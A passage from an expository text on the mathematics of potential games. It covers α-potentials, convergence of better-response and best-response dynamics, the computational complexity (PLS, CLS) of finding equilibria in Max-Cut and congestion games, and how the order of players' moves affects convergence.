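where the maximum is over players i and profiles. The terms inside the sum are the differences that the cross-derivative test requires to be zero, so α depends on how badly the game fails the test. Suppose each unit sold by firm 2 lowers firm 1's price by 1, but each unit sold by firm 1 lowers firm 2's price by 1.01, and each firm can make at most 6 units. The cross derivatives differ by 0.01, so α = 36/2 × 0.01 = 0.18. This is small compared with the firms' profits of about 16 at equilibrium. It is also cautious, since these firms' best responses still converge to an equilibrium without any threshold.

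The same paper tests the threshold in simulations on 100 random networks of 100 players, each of whom chooses a number between −1 and 1. A player gains by agreeing with some of the others and disagreeing with the rest, and the influence between two players is almost the same in both directions. The average α was 0.000078. With a threshold of 2α, best responses converged in all 100 networks, after 851 steps on average. Without a threshold, they converged within 10,000 steps in 89 networks, taking about 1,828 steps. The other 11 runs may have been cycling or just slow, so the experiment doesn't show that the threshold was necessary for convergence. But the threshold made the process faster, with similar total payoffs and a tiny loss of accuracy.

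An α-potential is useful only if α is small. Guo, Li and Zhang (2024) point out in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* that if no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the constant function 0 is a 2M-potential, because no gain can exceed 2M. This potential is no help, since every profile in such a game is already a 2M-equilibrium. They also study games that unfold over time, in some of which each of N players is affected by the others only through the overall distribution of their situations and choices. One player then has little influence on another, so α shrinks in proportion to 1/N, even if the players have different costs.

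### Near-potential games without a threshold

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, by Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, analyzes where better responses lead when a game is close to an exact potential game and players accept any gain, not only those larger than ε.

The maximum pairwise difference measures the distance between two games with the same players and strategies. It is the largest difference, over all unilateral deviations, between the mover's gain in one game and his gain in the other. It compares gains rather than payoffs because adding 1 to every payoff changes no one's incentives. A game is within distance α of an exact potential game if and only if it has an α-potential. If an exact potential game lies within distance α, its potential is an α-potential for the original game. Conversely, if a game has an α-potential, then giving every player that function as a payoff produces an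 exact potential game within distance α.

The closest exact potential game is the one whose potential P makes the largest error as small as possible. Candogan and colleagues show that finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. For a two-by-two game, the argument used earlier for matching pennies is enough. If the gains around the four-move path add up to S, the largest error is at least |S|/4, and spreading the error evenly over the four moves achieves this minimum. For Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum is 1/4, so the α-potential given earlier is the best possible.

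Suppose that at each step one player is chosen at random, each with positive probability, and switches to a better response if he has one. If the game is within α of an exact potential game and has h strategy profiles, then with probability 1 the players eventually reach the set of hα-equilibria and never leave it.

The proof uses the fact that random moves in a finite game eventually lead the players either to an equilibrium or into a set of profiles that they revisit forever. In the second case, take a profile r in the set, and let g be the most that any player can gain by switching at r. The players sometimes make that switch, and they can always return to r by further improvements, which gives a closed path of at most h moves. The first move gains g and each later move gains a positive amount, so the gains add up to at least g. The changes in P around the path add up to zero, and each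 gain differs from the change in P by at most α, so the gains add up to at most hα. Therefore g ≤ hα.

In the paper's example, two colleagues each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If both work, each gets 90. If only one works, each gets 48 when the other shirks at home and −12 when the other shirks at the office. If they shirk in different places, each gets 24, and if they shirk in the same place, the first colleague gets 1 and the second gets −1. Replacing the 1 and −1 with 0 gives a game in which both always get the same payoff, so α = 1. Of the nine profiles, the only 9-equilibrium is the one where both work, so better responses lead there.

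The theorem is stronger than necessary for this example, because every improvement gains the mover at least 11, which is more than α, and so raises P. The game therefore has the finite improvement property, and the players reach an equilibrium whatever the order of moves. Two of the four moves in the loop through the four profiles where both shirk lower the mover's payoff by 23, so the loop is not an improvement cycle, although the paper describes it as one. The same argument works in any finite game where every improvement gains the mover more than α.

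The theorem is more useful when some gains are smaller than α, but the factor h makes its bound weak in large games. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 profiles. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a 10.24-equilibrium, but every profile is one because no player can gain more than 1. With a threshold of 0.02, the same players stop at a 0.02-equilibrium. A single switch changes P by at most 1.01, so P varies by at most 10.1. Each move raises P by more than 0.01, so the players make fewer than 10.1/0.01 = 1,010 moves.

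Candogan and coauthors prove a similar result for logit response, in which the player chosen to move picks each strategy with a probability that rises exponentially with its payoff, and so sometimes makes mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the profiles that the players still visit a positive share of the time are all 4hα-equilibria, and the value of P at these profiles is within 4(h − 1)α of its maximum. In the example of the two colleagues, P must therefore be at least 90 − 32 = 58, and only joint work reaches that value.

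The paper also has an example in which a tiny change in one payoff decides whether better responses ever stop. With that payoff set to −0.01, the game is:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 0 | −0.01, 2 |

From (A, A), player 1 gains 1 by switching to B, and player 2 then gains 2 by switching to B. Player 1 then gains 0.01 by going back to A, and player 2 gains 1 by going back to A, which returns play to (A, A). If we change the −0.01 to 0.01, (B, B) becomes an equilibrium and every improvement path ends there.

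With a threshold of 0.02, the players stop at (B, B) in both games, after at most three moves from any starting point. The general bound doesn't cover this threshold. It requires one above α, which is just over 1 here because the gains around the cycle add up to 4.01. A much lower threshold is enough in this case because the cycle depends on a single gain of 0.01.

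## How many moves can it take to reach an equilibrium?

An improvement path never visits the same profile twice, so in a game with n players and k strategies each, it has at most kⁿ − 1 moves. For 20 players with two strategies each, the bound is 1,048,575 moves.

Some games have paths this long. Take three players who each choose left or right, and list the eight profiles so that neighbours in the list differ in only one player's choice:

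LLL, LLR, LRR, LRL, RRL, RRR, RLR, RLL.

If every player's payoff is the profile's position in the list, from 0 to 7, each step along the list gains the mover 1, so better responses can visit all eight profiles. But player 1 can also switch straight from LLL to RLL and gain 7 in one move. The more important question is whether a game can have a starting profile from which every improvement path is long.

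In a congestion game with few resources, better-response paths can't be exponentially long in the number of players. Rosenthal's potential depends only on how many players use each resource, so with n players and m resources it takes at most (n + 1)ᵐ values, and it rises with every move. If 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, the number on road A determines the number on road B. The potential then has at most 1,001 values, so no path has more than 1,000 moves, although the game has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ profiles. When there are as many resources as players, this bound is exponential too.

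### The Max-Cut game

The standard example of slow convergence is a game on a network. Some pairs of players are linked, each link has a positive weight, and each player chooses left or right. A player's payoff is the total weight of their links to players on the other side. Let P be the weight of the cut, which is the total weight of the links between the two sides. When one player switches sides, only that player's links can enter or leave the cut, so P changes by exactly the change in that player's payoff.

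Suppose player 1's links to players 2 and 3 have weights 1 and 4, and the link between players 2 and 3 has weight 2. All three start on the left.

| Move | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 | P |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 goes right | 5, 1, 4 | 5 |
| Player 2 goes right | 4, 2, 6 | 6 |

Nobody can gain by switching now, so the process stops.

If the weights are whole numbers that add up to W, every gain is at least 1, so the earlier bound allows at most W moves. A long path therefore needs a large W. But large weights can be written with few digits (2¹⁰⁰ has only 31), so the bound can allow a huge number of moves even when the game has a short description.

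At an equilibrium, at least half the weight of each player's links must cross, or that player would switch. Summing over the players shows that the cut contains at least half the total weight. An equilibrium cut can still have only half the weight of the largest possible cut. Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and 4 sit in that order around a ring, with links of weight 1 between neighbours. If 1 and 2 are on the left and 3 and 4 are on the right, each player has one link that crosses and one that doesn't, so nobody gains by switching, and P is 2. If the players alternate sides around the ring, P is 4.

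Finding the heaviest cut, which maximises the potential, is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Goemans and Williamson's algorithm from the 1990s finds a cut with at least about 0.878 of the maximum weight. Later researchers showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction on all networks if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Finding an equilibrium is a different problem, because each player only has to compare his own two options.

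### The complexity class PLS

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A full payoff table for n players with k strategies each has n·kⁿ entries, so an algorithm that takes the table as input can find the equilibria in polynomial time by checking every profile. Finding an equilibrium quickly is therefore a hard problem only when the game has a much shorter description. A congestion game has one, because it can be described by its strategies and a list of costs for each resource.

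Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, for polynomial local search, in 1988. It contains problems in which one looks for a solution that no small change improves. More exactly, every instance has a set of candidate solutions, each candidate has a value and a set of neighbours, and there are three polynomial-time algorithms:

1. one that produces some candidate to start from;
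2. one that computes a candidate's value;
3. one that takes a candidate and either returns a neighbour with a higher value or reports that there is none.

The task is to find a candidate for which the third algorithm reports no better neighbour. In a congestion game, the candidates are the strategy profiles, the neighbours of a profile are the profiles that one player can reach by changing strategy, and the value is the potential P. The third algorithm only has to find a better response if one exists.

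A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. One turns an instance of A into an instance of B, and the other turns any local optimum of the B instance into a local optimum of the A instance. A problem is PLS-complete if it belongs to PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. Nobody has found one, and most researchers expect that none exists. Because every PLS problem has a solution, none is NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which few researchers believe.

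Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding an equilibrium of the Max-Cut game is PLS-complete. Researchers still often use their result as the starting point for new reductions. *Compensation Design* (2026) uses it to show that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in a game where agents decide whether to take part in return for pay.

Very unequal weights are enough to make such problems hard. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) studies true-or-false variables with a ranked list of conditions on them. Each condition involves four variables and outweighs all later conditions combined. Finding an assignment that no single change improves is PLS-complete in this case as well.

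### Congestion games

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. A simplified version of their reduction starts from the Max-Cut game and replaces each link of weight w with two resources, left and right. Each resource costs nothing if one player uses it, and costs each player w if two use it. A player who chooses left uses the left resources of all his links, and a player who chooses right uses the right ones. His cost is the weight of his links to players on his own side, which equals the total weight of his links minus his payoff in the Max-Cut game. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. The paper's own reduction uses groups of three players instead of pairs.

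They found one important case that is easy:

| Kind of congestion game | Finding a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| General | PLS-complete |
| All players have the same strategies | PLS-complete |
| Players choose routes in a network, with different origins and destinations | PLS-complete |
| Players choose routes in a network, with one origin and one destination | Polynomial time |

The easy case requires that delays never fall as traffic grows. Replace each road with n parallel lanes that hold one car each, where the first lane has the delay a lone driver would face, the second has the delay each of two drivers would face, and so on. Sending n cars through this network with the smallest total delay minimises Rosenthal's sum of arrival delays, which is −P, and fast algorithms for such flow problems have long existed. For the three drivers, the lanes have delays of 1, 2 and 3 on road A and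 2, 4 and 6 on road B. The three smallest delays are 1, 2 and 2, so two drivers take A and one takes B. The flow algorithm finds a potential maximiser without following an improvement path.

Fabrikant and colleagues also showed that in each of the three hard cases some games have starting profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, so it would hold even if somebody found a fast algorithm for PLS-complete problems. Finding an equilibrium that better responses can reach from a given profile is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

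### Long paths in simple games

Even very simple games can have long paths. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, constructed an optimisation problem that we can read as a game. The game has 2n + 1 players in a line, each with five strategies. For each pair of neighbours, both players receive the same payoff, which depends on their two choices. The player at one end also receives a payoff that depends only on his own choice. A player's total is the sum of the payoffs he receives. The sum of all the payoffs in the game, counting each shared payoff once, is an exact potential.

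At every step from the starting profile, exactly one player has a better response, and that player has only one, which raises that player's payoff by exactly 1. The path has 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 moves, which is 8,185 with 21 players (n = 10) and 8,388,601 with 41 players (n = 20). Changing the order of moves can't shorten the path, because there is never a choice of move. Yet a computer can find an equilibrium quickly by working along the line of players from one end to the other and keeping the best total for each choice of the latest player. Unlike PLS-completeness, which concerns all algorithms, the length of the path concerns only better responses.

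If each player in such a line has two strategies instead of five, every improvement path has at most on the order of n² moves, whatever the payoffs. For three and four strategies, nobody knows whether some starting profiles have only exponentially long improvement paths to an equilibrium.

For the Max-Cut game, the answer depends on how many links each player has. Heimann and colleagues summarise what is known:

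| Most links any player has | Length of improvement paths | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most on the order of n² | Polynomial time |
| 4 | Exponential from some starting profiles, in every order | Not known to be PLS-complete |
| 5 | Exponential from some starting profiles, in every order | PLS-complete |

### Moving only for a percentage gain

Since exact equilibria can take so long to reach, one might settle for approximate ones. For congestion games, computer scientists usually use the relative thresholds mentioned earlier, where a player moves only if doing so cuts his cost by more than a fraction ε, such as 5%.

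Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't help in general. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (Skopalik and Vöcking, 2008) proves that it is PLS-complete to find a profile from which no player can cut his cost by a given factor. This holds for any polynomial-time computable factor above 1, so it is hard even to find a profile where no player can cut his cost to a hundredth.

Chien and Sinclair found a class of games where a relative threshold does help. All players must have the same strategies, and each resource must have α-bounded jumps, which means that one more user multiplies its cost by at most α. If the cost is proportional to the number of users, α is 2, because the largest jump is from one user to two. Among the players who can cut their costs by more than the fraction ε, the one with the largest percentage saving moves. If costs are whole numbers and no player's cost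 ever exceeds C, the process stops after at most about

(nα/ε) · log(nC)

moves, where log is the natural logarithm. For 10 players with α = 2, ε = 0.05 and C = 1,000, this is about 3,700. The proof works with K = −P, the total of the arrival costs.

1. Suppose player i moves and his cost falls from cᵢ to cᵢ′. Any other player j could have copied his new strategy. On each resource j would meet at most one more user than i does, so he would pay at most αcᵢ′.
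2. Player i has the largest percentage saving, so cᵢ′/cᵢ ≤ αcᵢ′/cⱼ, and therefore cⱼ ≤ αcᵢ. Nobody pays more than α times what the mover was paying.
3. K is at most the sum of all the players' costs, which is at most nαcᵢ. The mover saves more than εcᵢ, so K falls by more than the fraction ε/(nα).
4. K starts at nC or less, is a whole number, and shrinks by at least this fraction with every move. It can do so at most about (nα/ε) · log(nC) times.

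The same idea works if an adversary chooses the order, as long as every player gets a chance to move within every T turns. The number of turns is then at most about

T · n(α + 1)/(ε(1 − ε)) · log(nC).

In a round-robin, T = n, and for the same 10 players the bound is about 58,000 turns, many of which may pass without a move. The proof follows the player with the highest cost at the start of a stretch of T turns. If his cost falls while he waits, other players must have left his resources, and the reductions in their own costs lower K by at least ε times the fall in his. If he can then move, the reduction in his own cost lowers K as well. If he can't, copying another player's strategy wouldn't lower his cost enough to allow a move, so everyone else's cost must be a sizeable fraction of his, and any move they make lowers K substantially.

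Chien and Sinclair also let players have different thresholds. Players with small thresholds can't force a player with a large one to move often, because the number of times that players with thresholds of at least ε have a move available depends on ε and the largest threshold, not on the smaller ones. But a player with a large threshold may have to wait a long time to move. In one of their examples, such a player can move only after the others, who accept any gain, have finished an exponentially long path.

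The condition that all players can choose from the same strategies is essential. Skopalik and Vöcking constructed games with bounded jumps where players have different strategies available and, from some starting profile, every path of large percentage improvements is exponentially long.

Short paths can still exist if somebody coordinates the moves. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) gives a fast algorithm for games in which each resource's cost is a linear function of the number of users, with no negative coefficients. It ends at a profile where no player can cut his cost by a factor of more than 2 + ε. The algorithm sorts players into blocks by the cost each would have if he were alone, and starts with the highest-cost block. In each phase, players in the current block move only if they can cut their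 cost by a factor of at least slightly more than 2, while players in the next block also move for much smaller improvements. The current block then stops moving for good. Each move is a best response, but players have to wait for their phase.

### Why an absolute threshold is easier

These hardness results are consistent with the earlier bound of n/ε moves for payoffs between 0 and 1, because ε in that bound is an absolute amount. A player whose cost is 10⁻²⁰ gains almost nothing by halving it. That move meets a relative threshold but not an absolute one, and it raises P so little that a path can contain a vast number of such moves.

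In the line game with 21 players, some payoffs are around 10²³. If we rescale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, each of the 8,185 moves gains only about 10⁻²³. If players move only when the gain exceeds an absolute threshold, then with any reasonable threshold they stay at the starting profile. That profile is a very good approximate equilibrium, although it is thousands of moves away from an exact one.

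To guarantee an exact equilibrium, ε must be smaller than the smallest possible gain, which makes n/ε exponential in the number of digits of the payoffs. Finding an approximate equilibrium can become hard again even with two players if ε is small enough. In *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2026), two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and share a smooth cost. It is PLS-hard to find a profile from which neither player can reduce the cost by more than ε by changing their number by at most r, when ε is proportional to r raised to a power slightly greater than 2.

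A relative threshold also depends on the level of costs, while an absolute one does not. A player who can cut his cost from 1 to ½ saves 50%. If we add 99 to all his costs, the same move still saves ½, but that is now 0.5%. Adding the constant does not change the exact potential. Chien and Sinclair used this to show that finding an exact equilibrium remains PLS-complete in their class of games. They started from a hard game and added constants to the costs until the jumps were bounded with α = 2. The exact equilibria stayed the same, but they point out that the approximate equilibria of the new game may bear little relation to those of the old one.

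Finding an approximate local minimum of the potential K also isn't enough. Fast algorithms can find a profile from which no deviation lowers K by more than a small percentage. But if K is a million, a player at such a profile might still be able to cut his cost from 10 to 1, because that would lower K by only 0.0009%.

One might instead ignore the sizes of the gains and ask only that nobody plays his worst strategy. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) showed in *Avoiding the Worst* that this doesn't make the problem easier either. Finding a profile in which no player's strategy is strictly worse than all his others is PLS-complete in potential games, even when each player has, say, ten strategies. This result is for games given as circuits that compute the payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the process with ε = 0.05 still stops in fewer than 20n moves, but some players may then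 be using their worst strategy because all their strategies pay nearly the same.

### Random potentials

The games above are constructed to make convergence slow. *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games* (Durand and Gaujal, 2016) studies how long best responses take on average. In its model, N players have A strategies each, the potential of every profile is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the players take turns in a fixed cycle.

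| | On average, for large N | N = 100, A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | log N plus a constant of at most 1.78 | at most about 6.4 |
| Turns, including those without a move | 1.78 N | about 178 |
| Comparisons between two profiles | 1.78 (A − 1)(N − 1) | about 1,590 |

Here 1.78 is e^γ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The last N − 1 turns only confirm that nobody wants to move, so the players reach the equilibrium after about 0.78 N turns. In the worst case they need N·Aᴺ⁻¹ turns, the number of ways to pick a player and fix everyone else's strategy, which is 10¹⁰¹ in the example. Once a player has best-responded to the others' strategies, P is as high as it can be against those strategies. Every later move raises P, so he can face the same strategies again only if nobody has moved since.

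To find the averages, suppose that every profile a player considers is new and that the potentials are rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The process can then be described by the current potential y and the number of players in a row who are content with their actions. The next player compares y with the potentials of A − 1 other profiles. With probability yᴬ⁻¹ all of them are lower, so he stays and the count rises by one. Otherwise he moves to the profile with the highest potential, y rises to that value, and the count goes back to one, for the player who just moved. The process stops when the count reaches N.

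These two numbers form a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the present values and not on how the players got there. This gives an equation for the expected number of remaining moves. If the players start at the lowest potential, its solution is

∫₀¹ exp(v + v²/2 + … + vᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)) dv.

The sum in the exponent is the beginning of the series for −log(1 − v), so the integrand is close to 1/(1 − v) until v gets to within about 1/N of 1. Integrating 1/(1 − v) up to that point gives log N, which does not depend on the number of strategies A. Players sometimes meet profiles they have already considered, but Durand and Gaujal show that the effect of these repeats on the averages vanishes as N grows.

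They also prove that no other order of moves, and no other algorithm that looks up one player's payoffs at a time, beats the fixed cycle on average, up to a difference that vanishes as N grows.

Such games have many equilibria. A profile is an equilibrium when none of its (A − 1)N neighbours has a higher potential, which happens with probability 1/((A − 1)N + 1). In the example, this probability is 1/901.

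Real games don't resemble the random model. If one driver in a thousand changes roads, P hardly changes, whereas in the random model the new potential is unrelated to the old one. A random potential also has no short description, because it needs a separate number for each of the Aᴺ profiles. Durand and Gaujal concede that good average performance may not carry over to real-world games, and present their analysis as a first step without more information.

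### Small random changes to the payoffs

Smoothed analysis falls between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses the game, then independent random noise slightly changes each weight or cost, and we measure the expected number of moves. The parameter φ is an upper bound on the probability density of the noisy numbers, which lie between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 they are uniformly random, and as φ grows the noise shrinks and the model approaches the worst case.

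Noise helps because a path can be long only if nearly all its gains are tiny. In the Max-Cut game, a mover's gain is a sum of link weights, each with a plus or minus sign. If we fix all but one of these weights, the chance that the gain lies between 0 and δ is at most φδ. But there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of a mover and the other players' sides, and some of them will produce a tiny gain by chance. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, therefore studied whole sequences of moves and showed that a long sequence is very unlikely to consist only of tiny gains.

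One bound for any network of n players is φ·n^O(√log n) moves, which grows slightly faster than any fixed power of n. If every pair of players is linked, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) gives a bound of order φ·n^7.83. If each player has O(log n) links, *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010) shows that the number of moves is polynomial with high probability.

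In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) let up to three players switch sides together whenever this makes the cut heavier. They constructed networks where this process can take a number of steps exponential in √n, even with noise.

*A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2024) bounds the expected number of moves when random noise is added to the resource costs and players move only if their old cost is more than 1 + ε times the new one. With n players, m resources and noise of density at most φ, the bound is on the order of n²m³φ/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. It holds from any starting profile and for any order of moves, without any condition on symmetry or jumps in cost.

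This follows from combining two bounds on the number of moves. Let c be the smallest of the nm noisy costs. Each move saves more than εc, and K is at most nm, so there are at most nm/(εc) moves. The chance that c is below x is at most nmφx, so a tiny c is rare. Even then, the number of moves is at most (n + 1)ᵐ, because P has at most that many values, and these rare cases add only a factor of about m·log n to the average.

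These results concern approximate equilibria. Giannakopoulos notes that for exact equilibria of congestion games, earlier smoothed analysis covers only a rather restrictive class.

### Mixed equilibria

An algorithm might have an easier task if it could return a mixed equilibrium, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. In the Max-Cut game, the problem becomes trivial. If everyone picks a side by tossing a fair coin, each player expects to cut half the weight of his links whichever side he picks, so nobody can gain by playing differently.

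In other potential games, mixed equilibria are harder to find. For finite games in general, finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for PPAD, the class that captures the search for fixed points of continuous functions. For potential games, the problem lies in both PPAD and PLS, so it is unlikely to be as hard as the hardest problems in either. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proves that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for the class of problems in both, which is named CLS, for continuous local search.

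Their proof uses interactions among five players at a time, which left open whether games on networks are easier. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) shows that finding a mixed equilibrium is still CLS-complete in two kinds of network game. In the first, players choose routes and each road's delay is proportional to its traffic. In the second, each player has two strategies and both players on a link get the same payoff from it. The Max-Cut game is a special case of the second kind, but the coin-tossing trick fails once a link can reward one strategy more than the other.

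### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Some equilibria depend on players never making mistakes. Suppose two players each choose x or y, and both receive 1 if both choose x and 0 otherwise. Both choosing y is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose x by mistake, x is the better choice. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games where players make every possible mistake with some small probability, as that probability goes to zero. Here, the only perfect equilibrium is for both players to choose x.

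Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2026) that finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete in potential games with short descriptions, which makes it as hard as finding any pure equilibrium. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time in network congestion games where all players have the same origin and destination.

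However, best-response paths to the two kinds of equilibrium can differ enormously in length. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed games in which best responses reach an ordinary equilibrium in polynomially many moves but need exponentially many to reach a perfect one, and other games in which the reverse is true. Mistakes can lengthen play by giving players a reason to leave an ordinary equilibrium. If two players both choose y, neither gains by switching in the ordinary game, but with small mistakes each gains by switching to x. In a larger game, that switch could be the first move of a long path. Mistakes can also shorten play, for example by breaking a tie between two best responses in favour of the one with the shorter path.

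## Does it matter in what order the players move?

The revision order is the rule that decides which player may move next. In a finite game with an exact potential, the players stop under almost any order, but some orders take far more turns than others, and the order can affect which equilibrium they reach if there are several. Among the three drivers, for example, it determines who ends up alone on road B. In a game without a potential, the order can also decide whether the players stop at all.

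As before, a turn may go to a player who has nothing to gain, so there can be many more turns than moves.

### Every player must keep getting turns

In a finite exact potential game, the players reach a pure equilibrium under any order that gives every player infinitely many turns. Every improvement path in such a game is finite, so some move is the last one. After that move, every player gets another turn and nobody moves, so nobody has a better response. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, call the order "essentially irrelevant" to whether best responses converge in potential games.

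The process can fail to reach an equilibrium if the order leaves out the one player who could improve. In Sen's game, suppose firm 3 starts by making one unit, and firms 1 and 2 then make one each. The price is 3. Firms 1 and 2 have nothing to gain, but firm 3 could raise its profit from 3 to 4 by making a second unit. If firms 1 and 2 take all the remaining turns, the firms stay at this profile forever, even though it is not an equilibrium.

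An adversary who chooses the order of turns can give any number of them to players who can't gain by moving. If he must keep giving every player turns, he can delay the equilibrium but not prevent it. Chien and Sinclair's condition, that every player gets a turn in every T consecutive turns, also limits the delay. As long as some player can gain, the next move comes within T turns, so if no improvement path is longer than K moves, the players reach an equilibrium within KT turns.

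With infinitely many strategies, players who take regular turns may never reach an equilibrium. In Powell's example, three players who best-respond in a fixed order circle around six corners of a cube forever. If each turn instead goes to a player picked at random with equal chances, they reach an equilibrium after 7.5 turns on average. At every stage of the cycle, one player's number has the opposite sign to the other two. If he is picked, he switches to their sign and moves to 2 or −2, and the others go to the same number when their turns come. If one of the other two is picked, he either stays put or takes the group to the next corner. The player with the odd sign has a one-in-three chance of being picked each turn, so this takes 3 turns on average. The remaining two moves take another 1.5 and 3 turns.

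### Three ways of using chance

Randomness can enter in several ways:

- **Uniform draw.** On each turn, a lottery picks one of the n players, each with probability 1/n.
- **Random permutation.** Each round gives every player one turn, in an order that chance determines afresh for every round.
- **Random better response.** The player whose turn it is picks one of his better responses at random, each with the same probability.

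The last of these concerns what the mover does, so it can go together with any revision order.

Under random permutations, every player gets a turn in every round, so the earlier proof applies directly. Under the uniform draw, the probability that a player never gets a turn is zero. While the profile is not an equilibrium, at least one player can gain by moving, and each draw picks such a player with probability at least 1/n. The probability that the next k draws all go to other players is at most (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so another move occurs with probability 1. Since a finite exact potential game allows only finitely many improving moves, the players reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

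The same reasoning gives the cost of the uniform draw. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let players make only ε-moves. We know that there are fewer than n/ε moves. Before each one, some player has an ε-move and the lottery picks him with probability at least 1/n, so the average wait is at most n turns. The expected number of turns is therefore at most

n · (n/ε) = n²/ε.

With 10 players and ε = 0.05, that is 2,000 turns.

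A similar bound holds when the players take turns in round-robin order or in a randomly permuted order. If a whole round passes without a move, every player has declined to move from the same profile, so that profile is an ε-equilibrium. Every earlier round contains at least one move, so there are fewer than n/ε of them. The last move therefore also comes within n²/ε turns.

When the three drivers all start on road B, drawing the next player uniformly at random is only slightly slower than a round-robin. The first driver drawn moves to A. Either of the two drivers left on B would then gain by moving, and each draw picks one of them with probability 2/3, so the second move takes 1.5 turns on average. The two moves together take 2.5 turns on average, compared with 2 in a round-robin.

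An outside observer can't be sure that the drivers have finished until he sees the two who did not make the last move each pass up a chance to move. This takes 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 more turns on average under the uniform draw and 2 under the round-robin.

### Which order is quickest depends on the game

Ten people stand in a line, and each decides whether to use a new messaging app. Using it costs 1 and brings a benefit of 2 for each neighbour who also uses it. Person 10 likes the app enough to gain 1, net of the cost, even if nobody else uses it. This game has an exact potential, which is twice the number of neighbouring pairs who both use the app, minus the number of users among persons 1 to 9, plus 1 if person 10 uses it. If nobody has the app at first, only person 10 can gain by switching. Once person 10 has switched, only person 9 can gain, then only person 8, and so on down the line.

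In a contrasting game, ten people each gain 1 from the app whatever the others do. Both games take exactly ten moves, but the number of turns varies widely.

| Revision order | Turns in the line | Turns if the choices are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin from person 10 to person 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Round-robin from person 1 to person 10 | 91 | 10 |
| Random permutation each round | at most 62 on average | 10 |
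| Uniform draw | 100 on average | about 29 on average |

In the line, the round-robin that starts with person 1 wastes almost every turn, because each person's turn comes just before that of the neighbour he is waiting for. A random permutation needs only about 6.2 rounds, because two or three neighbours often move in the right order within one round. Under the uniform draw, each of the ten moves takes ten turns on average. If the choices are separate, the uniform draw wastes turns on people who already have the app, and the last person without it waits ten turns on average.

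No order of moves is fastest in every game, but the right-hand column is consistent with Durand and Gaujal's result that a fixed cycle is fastest on average in random potential games.

### Random turns on a network

With continuous strategies, best responses may approach an equilibrium without ever reaching it, so one can only ask how fast they get close. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, answer this for the uniform draw. Each of n players in a network picks an activity level between 0 and 1, such as how much to heat a flat, and a neighbour's activity reduces the player's own need by a factor δ. The best response is 1 minus δ times the neighbours' total activity, or 0 if that is negative. One payoff function with this best response is

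uᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − δxᵢ · (total activity of i's neighbours).

The cross derivative for two linked players is −δ on both sides, so the game has an exact potential.

The authors measure time in rounds of n turns, so that each player gets one turn per round on average. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks roughly like

exp(−(1 + δλ)T)

after T rounds. Here λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network among the players with positive activity. It is zero if none of them are linked and negative otherwise. For four players in a ring λ is −2. With δ = 0.25 the distance halves about every 1.4 rounds, but with δ = 0.49 halving it takes about 35 rounds.

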